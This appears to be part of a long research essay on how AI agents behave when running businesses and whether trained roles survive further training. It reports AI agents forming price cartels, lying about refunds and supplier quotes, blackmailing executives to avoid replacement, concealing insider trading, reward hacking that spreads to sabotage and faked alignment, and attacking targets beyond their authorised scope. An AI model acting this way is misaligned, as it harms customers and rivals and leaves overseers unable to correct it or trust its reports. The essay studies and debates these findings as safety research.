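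The law can address harms that customers never notice, though El and Zou point out that companies may be held responsible for deceptive AI only once someone establishes their legal liability. Pricing is a harder case because competition law often requires proof that firms made an agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because "collusion" has a specific legal meaning. Their results suggest that regulators can't judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone, because the information it receives and how often it acts can determine whether shoppers pay more.

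Insurance could make owners care about harm to other people before it happens. If the law made chains pay for the damage their managers caused, insurers would have a reason to test those managers and charge more to cover the dishonest ones. This would give buyers another reason to prefer restrained systems, in addition to those Grace gives.

However, insurers depend on their clients having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 chains, each with a 1% chance a year of causing 50 million in damage. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, costing 500 million. If all the chains use the same AI, and any failure hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years but owes 50 billion in a year when the AI fails. It might therefore limit how many of its clients could use the same AI. In Dutta and Radner's model, differences between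 firms let managers who don't maximise profit find funding, and such a limit would also preserve some of those differences.

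## How AI agents have behaved when given a business to run

Models of competition suggest which AI managers would prosper, but we can't learn from them what kind developers are producing. Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of shops, vending machines and online businesses, some real and some simulated. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in many of the tests.

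An agent running a business might be maximising its bank balance, playing the role of a decent professional, playing the role of a ruthless trader, or acting incoherently with no stable aim. Suppose a customer asks an AI-run vending machine business for a $3 refund on a faulty drink, and nobody will check whether the agent pays.

| Kind of system | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Maximiser of the balance | Pays only if refusing would cost more than $3 in lost sales |
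| Decent professional | Pays |
| Ruthless trader | Refuses, even if losing the customer would cost more than $3 |
| Incoherent system | Pays some customers and refuses others, for no consistent reason |

We can't tell from a single refusal whether the agent is a maximiser or just acting like a ruthless trader. Cases where ruthlessness loses money, or where the same model behaves differently in another job, help distinguish the two.

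### Shopkeepers that were too kind

In early 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

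Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discount codes to people who pestered it. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but went back to offering them within days.

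A profit maximiser would have taken the $100. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was too willing to agree to requests because it had been trained as a helpful assistant, so it may still have been acting partly in that role while running the business. But some of its mistakes don't fit any sensible role. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. It also claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract, and promised to deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

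Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Claudius also had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. The business now rarely lost money in any given week.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, to put more pressure on it to perform. Cash sent messages about discipline and building an empire, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents sometimes chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". Casting a model as a hard-headed chief executive seems to have changed how it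 talked more than how it made decisions. This suggests that a short description of a role may not be enough to produce the right conduct.

The agents did stop when people told them they were about to break the law. Both were ready to fix a price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee explained that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the deal and apologised. It may have been acting as a decent professional would, or just agreeing with whoever spoke last.

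Andon Labs has since put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to open a store and turn a profit. Luna interviewed about 20 people and hired staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

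One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) recounts that Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded this as "no issue".

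After about five months, the shop had taken in roughly $20,000, about what Andon Labs had paid Anthropic to use its models. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a little over $60,000 of the original budget remained. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the staff watched for problems themselves. Luna was kind to its workers but lacked much of what a competent manager knows.

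In November 2026, a Stockholm café run by another AI agent, Mona, was also failing to make a profit. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

These shops sold ordinary goods in places that people had chosen for them. In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models had to think of their own business ideas and sell to real customers. Each of three models started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The models had bank accounts, web hosting and email, but no human help, and they weren't allowed to contact strangers to find customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the launch date as 30 November 2026. All fifteen businesses lost money.

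| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that did no business and kept the $1,000 would have beaten every entrant. Three days is also too short to judge a new company, so the test is better evidence of how agents handle a launch than of whether they could make a business profitable.

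Claudius and Luna are good evidence that current training doesn't automatically turn an instruction to make a profit into a single-minded pursuit of money. They are much weaker evidence about systems far more capable than people. An agent that customers can talk into giving away a tungsten cube couldn't carry out a long deception, so its failure to try one isn't evidence of restraint.

### A year with a vending machine

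Andon Labs had built a simulated business, Vending-Bench, before it helped with the office shop. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Petersson, reported in the original *Vending-Bench* paper (2025) that the best models made a profit in most runs. But every model failed in some runs, for instance because it forgot orders or misread a delivery schedule, and it rarely recovered. Those failures look like incoherence, since they served no goal.

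In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, pays a $2 daily fee and deals with unhappy customers. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Under its instructions, the agent's primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In some tests, the prompt also told models to do whatever it takes. These are some of the leading results from September 2026, averaged over five runs.

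| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 ± 1,604 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 ± 1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $7,524 ± 1,346 |

There are too few runs to tell whether Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.7. But the best models now keep a steady pace all year and find good prices, so incoherence explains much less of their behaviour than it did in 2025.

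Some Claude models also cheated. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and did none of the other things. When it refused to fix prices, its reason was the possible consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but only an agent that refuses on ethical grounds would be likely to continue refusing if it became sure that nobody would catch it.

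Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, showed some of the older behaviour again. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. It also planned to make a rival depend on it as a wholesale customer so that it could control the rival's prices. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, because the agent sought power over someone else as a means to money. But plenty of human wholesalers have had the same idea, so the model could also have learned it as part of the role.

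In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" and offer "plausible deniability". The model clearly had a professional schema, since it could identify price-fixing as an offence. Violet Hour hoped such a schema would keep plans like this from being considered at all, but here the model considered the plan and looked for an acceptable-sounding way to describe it.

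Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. An agent that only maximised its balance would refuse only if the fraud seemed likely to lose money. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an offence rather than how much harm it does. Alternatively, the model may be playing a sharp trader, who in the popular image bluffs suppliers and makes quiet deals with rivals but doesn't commit insurance fraud as a criminal would. Researchers could test this by making the fraud impossible to detect. A model that had refused because of the risk of detection should then agree, while one playing a sharp trader should still refuse.

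### Competing with other agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, where they can email, trade with and undercut one another. Each gets its own score. Andon Labs ran Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five times. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Andon Labs then ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same tendency to collude, a gap this large or larger would appear about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Even allowing for this, it sent messages about coordination more than twice as often.

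Despite its scheming, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 had stayed out of every cartel. This counts against the idea that Fable 5 was doing whatever earned the most, though it might have been a maximiser with poor judgement. GPT-5.5's conduct also shows that a model told to maximise its bank balance won't necessarily fix prices. But Petersson has mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money, according to etailment, and Opus 4.7 made more than Fable 5 when each ran a machine alone. Whether dishonesty pays seems to depend on the rivals and the rules.

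In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed under human pseudonyms. They knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that Sol persuaded the others to agree to a minimum price of $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

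Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin on each bottle to undercut its rivals. It could then win their customers until they responded. A maximiser might well do this, but so might an AI playing a character from a film about Wall Street.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It also made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Yet Sol finished slightly ahead, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, while Kimi K3 had about $3,200. (Both Vending Times and TechRepublic give $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the contest, but that was its average when running a machine alone.) According to TechFeed, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the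 least deceptive of its recent models five days before these results were reported. A low rate of deception in a developer's own tests evidently doesn't guarantee honest dealing in a market.

Fable 5 behaved differently in the simulations and in the real shop. In simulation, it tried to make a competitor dependent on it. In July, Luna, running on the same model in San Francisco, forgave the employee who opened the shop 91 minutes late. An agent with one fixed utility function for money should have treated both situations as ways to earn it. A role-player could be ruthless as a trader and forgiving as a manager, because the two jobs evoke different patterns.

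However, the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The instructions differed, and dealing with a late employee is a different problem from responding to a rival's prices. Fable 5 also knew that its customers in the simulation weren't real, and reasoned that it could therefore skip a payment. People do things in games that they wouldn't usually do in real life, so the misconduct might exaggerate what Fable 5 would do with real customers. But an agent that wrongly decided its real customers were simulated could cheat them, believing that it was harming no one.

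When their instructions measure success only in money, the Claude models in these tests seem to me to act more like ruthless traders than maximisers. This is only partly reassuring, because a customer who never gets a refund loses the same $3 whether the model is playing a role or maximising. The tests also give little guidance about far more capable systems, because a model that could recognise every simulation could behave perfectly in all of them, whatever it planned to do elsewhere.

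### Agents with secrets to keep

Vending machine agents mostly cheat outsiders. Other researchers have tested whether an agent would deceive or harm the firm it works for.

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, describes an early example in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader at a simulated firm. The firm was under financial pressure, and GPT-4 received an insider tip about a lucrative trade. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It often made the trade anyway and then, without being instructed to lie, hid the real reason when it reported to its manager.

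A system maximising the firm's profits could do this, but so could a model continuing a familiar story about a desperate trader. GPT-4 misbehaved less when the researchers reduced the pressure. That fits the story explanation slightly better, though a maximiser might also take fewer risks when it had less to gain.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. The models could read and send company emails, and in some versions they learned that the company was about to replace them or had taken a new direction that conflicted with their assigned goal. Models from every developer sometimes deliberately harmed the company, for example by blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents to a competitor. Telling them not to do this made it less common but did not eliminate it.

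These models behaved very differently from Claudius, whose main fault was giving people what they asked for. We also wouldn't expect a decent professional facing dismissal to resort to blackmail. But Anthropic had deliberately built the scenarios so that harmful action was almost the only way for a model to protect its position or its goal. An email about an executive's affair, placed next to one about a planned shutdown, looks like the setup for a plot, and a model trained on a great many stories might infer what is supposed to happen next.

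In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on AI scheming more broadly. They compared it with early attempts to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They wanted clearer hypotheses and proper control conditions.

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, and the model blackmailed people far more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. This makes the objection that the model was just performing for its examiners less comforting. If it had been, we might have expected the reverse. The model's statement may not have reflected what it believed, though, and a model playing a role could say the situation is real as part of the role.

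Francesca Gomez later reused the blackmail scenario in *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), but gave models a legitimate alternative, an urgent channel for reporting concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail became much rarer across the ten models she tested. This fits a role-player that had turned to blackmail for lack of a better option, but it also fits a maximiser that judged the review to be its best chance of staying in place. Researchers could distinguish the two by having the review go against the model and seeing whether it accepts the decision.

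These studies are good evidence that a capable model can carry out a harmful plan without anyone asking for it, but they are poor evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary firm, because the scenarios were designed to provoke it. A system much more capable than people might not need an email placed in the scenario to give it leverage. It could find its own, in ways that no list of scenarios written by humans would fully cover.

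### Losing the balance

In all these tests, making more money was better. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose instead tested language models on tasks where getting more of something can be worse. The models controlled simple simulated quantities over many steps. In some tasks, a model had to keep a quantity close to a target, as a body does with its temperature. In others, it had to pursue two objectives at once, or harvest a resource slowly enough for it to grow back.

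The models often understood the task and did well at first. But in some runs they suddenly began to increase one quantity without limit, ignoring the target or neglecting the other objective, and they usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that this is more than ordinary confusion, because a confused model should make errors in all directions, while these models tended to pursue more of one thing.

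Their result is troubling for the supermarket AI, since much of a shop manager's work involves keeping things in balance, such as ordering enough milk for customers but not so much that it goes sour. Suppose an AI manager has a 1% chance each day of starting to order ever more stock, and never recovers by itself. The chance that it behaves well throughout a week-long trial is 0.99⁷, or about 93%, but the chance that it does so for a whole year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 3%. A company could therefore run many successful week-long trials without discovering a serious problem.

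An AI system that drifts into ordering without limit looks like a maximiser, but it may just be continuing a pattern. Language models tend to continue patterns, including those in their own earlier actions. If an agent happens to raises its milk order three days in a row, its record looks like that of someone who raises the order every day, and it may keep doing so. A maximiser would look for clever ways to get more milk and would resist if the owners tried to clear its record and restart it, but this kind of agent would do neither.

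The test didn't include owners who tried to intervene, so we can't tell from it which of these the models would have done. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and they worked with bare numbers rather than the details of a real business. Better memory and regular checks might fix the drift, just as procedures improved Claudius's prices. Training that rewards ever-higher scores might instead strengthen it, and lead the agent to pursue on purpose what it first did by mistake.

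## Do trained roles hold under further training and greater capability?

A model can know its role and still not follow it. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then looked for a term that would make it sound respectable. The owners of a supermarket chain would also keep changing their AI manager, by training it further on the chain's results and replacing it with more capable versions. Violet Hour's argument holds only if the professional schema persists through both changes.

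### How developers describe a role

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave, and use it in training. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic favours "good values and judgment over strict rules", and hopes that Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out any sensible rule for itself. *Claude's Constitution* also suggests asking what an exemplary professional would do in Claude's position, which is similar to Violet Hour's schema of a good business professional.

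Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that the document ranks Anthropic first among those Claude answers to, followed by the businesses that use Claude and then the people who talk to it. A supermarket chain could therefore direct its AI manager, but Anthropic's instructions would take priority.

Anthropic isn't sure that this kind of training will work. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's explanation that safety takes priority over Claude's own ethics because the attempt to give Claude good values might fail. Anthropic has also described shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science".

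Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) describe a small version of such training in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first trained a model on invented documents about its rules. Next they collected answers the model gave when shown the rules, kept the ones that followed them, and trained it to answer that way without being shown the rules. Finally, another model graded its answers against the rules, and reinforcement learning made the kinds of answer that scored well more common.

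### A character learned from human text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why training of this kind might produce a human-like role. To predict human writing, a model has to predict what people do. In one example story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To predict how the story continues, the model has to take into account what David wants. Marks and colleagues think a model learns to simulate a huge number of characters in this way, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

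The hypothesis explains some odd results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that this happens because a malicious character might secretly put flaws in a customer's code, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the user asks for insecure code, because writing it then no longer suggests malice. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

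Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls this wider misconduct. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training brought out a character the model had already learned.

If the supermarket's AI manager were rewarded for one small deception, it might learn that it is a crook and go on to falsify the accounts too. But it would still resemble a human crook, so people could often guess its next offence.

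Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task Claude likes and one it strongly dislikes. In 88% of the continuations, the coin gave the result that led to the task Claude likes, and in 1% it gave the other result. Claude was writing the user's words, so its preferences had affected text outside the Assistant's part of the conversation. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model typically gave the two results about equal chances.

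Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-seeking that doesn't come from a human character. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any person without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more training after the first stage would make goals that belong to no character more likely. They think this could happen if AI directly operated machinery across hundreds of factories. An AI that controlled the stock, lorries and prices of 300 shops would be closer to that case than a chatbot is. Still, they hadn't found that the hypothesis predicted behaviour any less well during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this later training.

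### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in programming tasks also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals elsewhere.

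Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, and told it which kinds of cheating were possible. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They then tested the models in other situations, including one where a trading assistant could get its role expanded by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct rose in the models that had learned to cheat, but not in those that never learned.

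One remedy is to close the loopholes. When Jose and Stastny fixed the faulty tasks, models trained on the fixed versions didn't develop the wider misconduct. But developers can't be sure of finding every loophole, so researchers have also looked for remedies that work even when a model cheats.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the models still learned to cheat, but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. This fits the comparison with the school play. However, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from the method in the models they tried, and Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened its effect. The remedy also leaves the original habit in place. An AI manager that learned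 to mislead auditors as part of an exercise might never blackmail anyone, but it would still be practised at misleading auditors.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. Once it was cheating, though, its overall misconduct score (higher is worse) ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't read the documents. A supermarket's owners could interview such a model at length and still misjudge how further training would change it.

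### Training that works against the role

Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when training directly rewards a model for breaking its role. They used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, and taught it rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way.

The share of these requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of reinforcement learning without the character training. With the training, it reached 60% after the same number of steps, but after 120 steps the two shares were about equal. Continuing to reward good conduct on some of the other requests slowed the rise further, and the share reached 65%.

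The trained role still affected how the models explained themselves, though it no longer prevented harmful answers. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was small. The model without character training did so before 34% of its harmful answers.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating at programming. On one set of impossible tasks, the rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% in the model without character training. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. But these models kept some of their role, as they still cheated less on written tasks unlike the ones in training, and their lying barely increased after the training on harmful requests.

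A simple calculation shows how a role could delay a change without preventing it. Suppose an AI manager's schema lets it mislead a supplier in one deal in 1,000, and each round of training on profit multiplies the odds of its doing so by 1.1. After n rounds, the odds are

(1 ÷ 999) × 1.1ⁿ.

The manager will mislead suppliers in half its deals after about 73 rounds. If the schema initially allowed one lie in a million deals instead of one in a thousand, this would take about 145 rounds, only twice as long.

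However, training can reward a lie only if the AI tells one. In 100,000 training deals, an AI with the weaker schema would tell about 100 lies, while one with the stronger schema would have a 90% chance of telling none. This supports Violet Hour's emphasis on which plans come to mind. An AI that almost never thinks of fraud gives training nothing to reinforce, but one that regularly considers fraud and usually rejects it will eventually commit some.

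#### Rules against profit

Khursheed's rewards conflicted directly with the rules. An owner's training would more often reward conduct that a decent manager and a greedy one would share. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models that chose ships for trading routes. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them were then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the rules and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship.

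When the charter and profit later conflicted, the models mostly kept the motive they had read about. Those with the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive and repeated the training. Charter-following fell to 13%, although the models still knew the charter and still said they preferred following rules to making a profit.

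Profit-seeking was fragile too, falling from 92% to 46% in the reverse experiment. The results therefore suggest that a few clear examples of behaviour can outweigh a large amount of text about values, not that training always pulls a model towards greed. If a model is trained on a supermarket's records, and in a few of the deals a manager misled a supplier and got a bonus for it, those deals could have a disproportionate influence on the model.

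The kind of later training also mattered. In another model, reading about the charter raised rule-following by 34% when Baines and colleagues then trained the model on example answers, but by only 8% when they used reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then took the more profitable option. Profit may have been easier to learn from rewards because finding the lowest price is simpler than checking several rules.

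Models also learned practised rules much better than rules they had only read about. In one experiment, the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model learned those five fully, with or without the earlier reading. It followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about them, and 19% if it hadn't. An AI manager might therefore be reliable about giving refunds, which come up every day, but much less reliable about a bankruptcy rule it has never had to use.

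#### Keeping up the practice

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) suggests that a system can keep a role if it continues to train on its earlier lessons. In this study, small simulated learners picked up rules of conduct from humans, then moved to an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. Their chance of breaking a rule rose from less than 1% to 99.9%. But learners that kept training on all their earlier lessons broke the rules at most 0.01% of the time.

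Khursheed's models did worse even though they still earned rewards for good conduct. One possible reason is that those rewards never covered the disguised requests that the training encouraged them to answer. If training on sales rewards a supermarket AI for a particular trick, general lessons about honesty might not be enough. Its developers would also need to reward honesty in the deals where the trick works.

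None of these experiments reproduces what large developers do. They used smaller models and much shorter character training, and developers don't publish all their methods. Khursheed and colleagues also cite more encouraging work, in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly after further reinforcement learning to improve the models' abilities. Such training is closer to ordinary practice than deliberately rewarding harm is. Roles seem to last fairly well when later training has other aims, but badly when it rewards breaking them.

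Anthropic hopes that explaining the reasons for its rules will make good values more likely to take hold. In Khursheed's experiments, models that learned reasons for their rules resisted the harmful training no better than models that learned the rules alone. But the reasons were strange, justifying honesty and safety by appeal to America's interests, so the experiments are a weak test of whether better explanations would help.

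### Agents that went beyond their limits in 2026

Some capable agents have also broken limits that they understood. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Khursheed and colleagues mention a Claude model that kept attacking real targets, arguing that they were simulated. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

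A pessimist can see these agents as early versions of what Yudkowsky described, because they worked around a limit they met while doing a task. Learning how the scorer works also looks like a small case of instrumental convergence, since it helps an agent score highly on almost any test.

Someone who favours the character hypothesis can answer that the Hugging Face agents were playing hackers in a contest, and that over-keen human hackers also go out of bounds and excuse it by telling themselves that the targets aren't real. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that one cause of such incidents could be reinforcement learning that rewards rule-breaking, which would fit either view.

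On either reading, a supermarket owner has the same problem, because knowing about the limit didn't stop the agents. But OpenAI noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour before releasing the model. If more capable models keep failing in ways that tests can detect, developers will at least have a chance to respond.

### Amodei and his critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that pessimists have mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof. He particularly doubts the assumption that an AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal in a consequentialist way. He says Anthropic's research has found models to be much more psychologically complex than that, and he points to its work on their characters. He still considers power-seeking a real risk, but not an inevitable one.

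In an online discussion of the essay, one critic argued that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world that helps explain markets, biology and computer security. On this view, present models don't seek power because they aren't yet very powerful, so their pleasant characters are weak evidence of how more powerful models would behave. The critic added that an AI that never came to seek power wouldn't be capable enough for the hardest things people want done, and that even if somebody built a capable and restrained one, somebody else could fairly easily build a stronger one without the restraint.

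A defender of Amodei answered that an AI can have an incentive without acting on it. A programming agent might see that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, but it could still just write the program, because training has shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code gets written. The defender accepted that people also reason about consequences, and that nobody could have reached the Moon without doing so. But experts in established fields often see the right move at once, and beginners who try to work everything out make more mistakes.

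The critic thought we should look at fierce competition, with few limits on what people can do or win, rather than at ordinary expertise. Running a supermarket falls somewhere between the two, because most of the work is routine but a price war or a takeover bid rewards a manager who finds an unexpected move.

If the critic counts any restrained system as too weak to test the theory, no amount of restraint could count against it. The prediction that somebody will build a less restrained rival is easier to test, but it concerns people and markets, and doesn't show that a role must give way inside an AI that has one. Khursheed's models are a problem for Amodei's point about complexity. They had several rules and a human-like way of reasoning about them, and they used that reasoning to excuse themselves.

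### How human-like must a safe role be?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems a complicated mix of strange drives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that this is plausible but denies that it would doom us. He wrote it shortly before joining Anthropic, where he became a lead author of the constitution.

Carlsmith agrees that if an AI optimised the whole future for slightly wrong values, the result would probably be worthless to us. But he doesn't think anyone should build an AI to do that. He wants AI that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown. Such an AI judges the action it is considering now. It refuses to lie even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later, and it shuts down when ordered even though it then can't obey any more orders.

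Carlsmith thinks such an AI could be safe with somewhat inhuman concepts. He imagines one that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some cases outside it. For example, a supermarket AI might not count a misleading entry in a stock database as a lie, because it hasn't said anything to anyone. If the AI only uses schmonesty to judge actions that come up in its normal work, the difference may never matter. Carlsmith compares this with software that recognises cats reliably without seeing them quite as we do. Asking the software for the most cat-like image possible would be a much harsher test, as Soares argued about faces.

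In his view, honesty should work as a filter, much as it does in Violet Hour's account of honest people. The AI rejects dishonest options and chooses among the rest for other reasons. But if it searches hard enough for options that satisfy those other reasons, a dishonest plan may still get through the filter, as the fraud did in the loan example.

Carlsmith recognises this as the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy, and counts it among the biggest difficulties for his approach. Another difficulty is deciding how much weight to give a rule, since the AI will break the rule when the stakes are high if it has too little weight, and will get little done if it has too much. Part of his answer is to put external limits on the AI as well as internal ones. An AI manager that can't move money without a second signature has fewer dangerous plans to choose from, so its filter doesn't have to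 be as good.

Carlsmith also worries about the step from testing to real use. Developers can safely test an AI only where it has no real opportunity to go rogue, and must then trust it where it does. An AI that was faking good behaviour would pass every test. Even an honest AI might behave differently when it first had real power, as some people do. He thinks developers might manage this step with AI of intermediate ability, which could then help find better ways to build its successors. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain a superintelligence.

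His argument makes Violet Hour's easier to defend in one respect. The schema only has to rule out the worst of the plans the AI actually encounters, so it no longer has to faithfully copy a human professional's.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could make progress by agreeing in advance what each view predicts.

| Test | Result that would favour lasting roles | Result that would favour erosion |
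|---|---|---|
| Reward dishonesty for much longer | Dishonesty levels off well below that of a model with no trained role | Both models end up equally dishonest |
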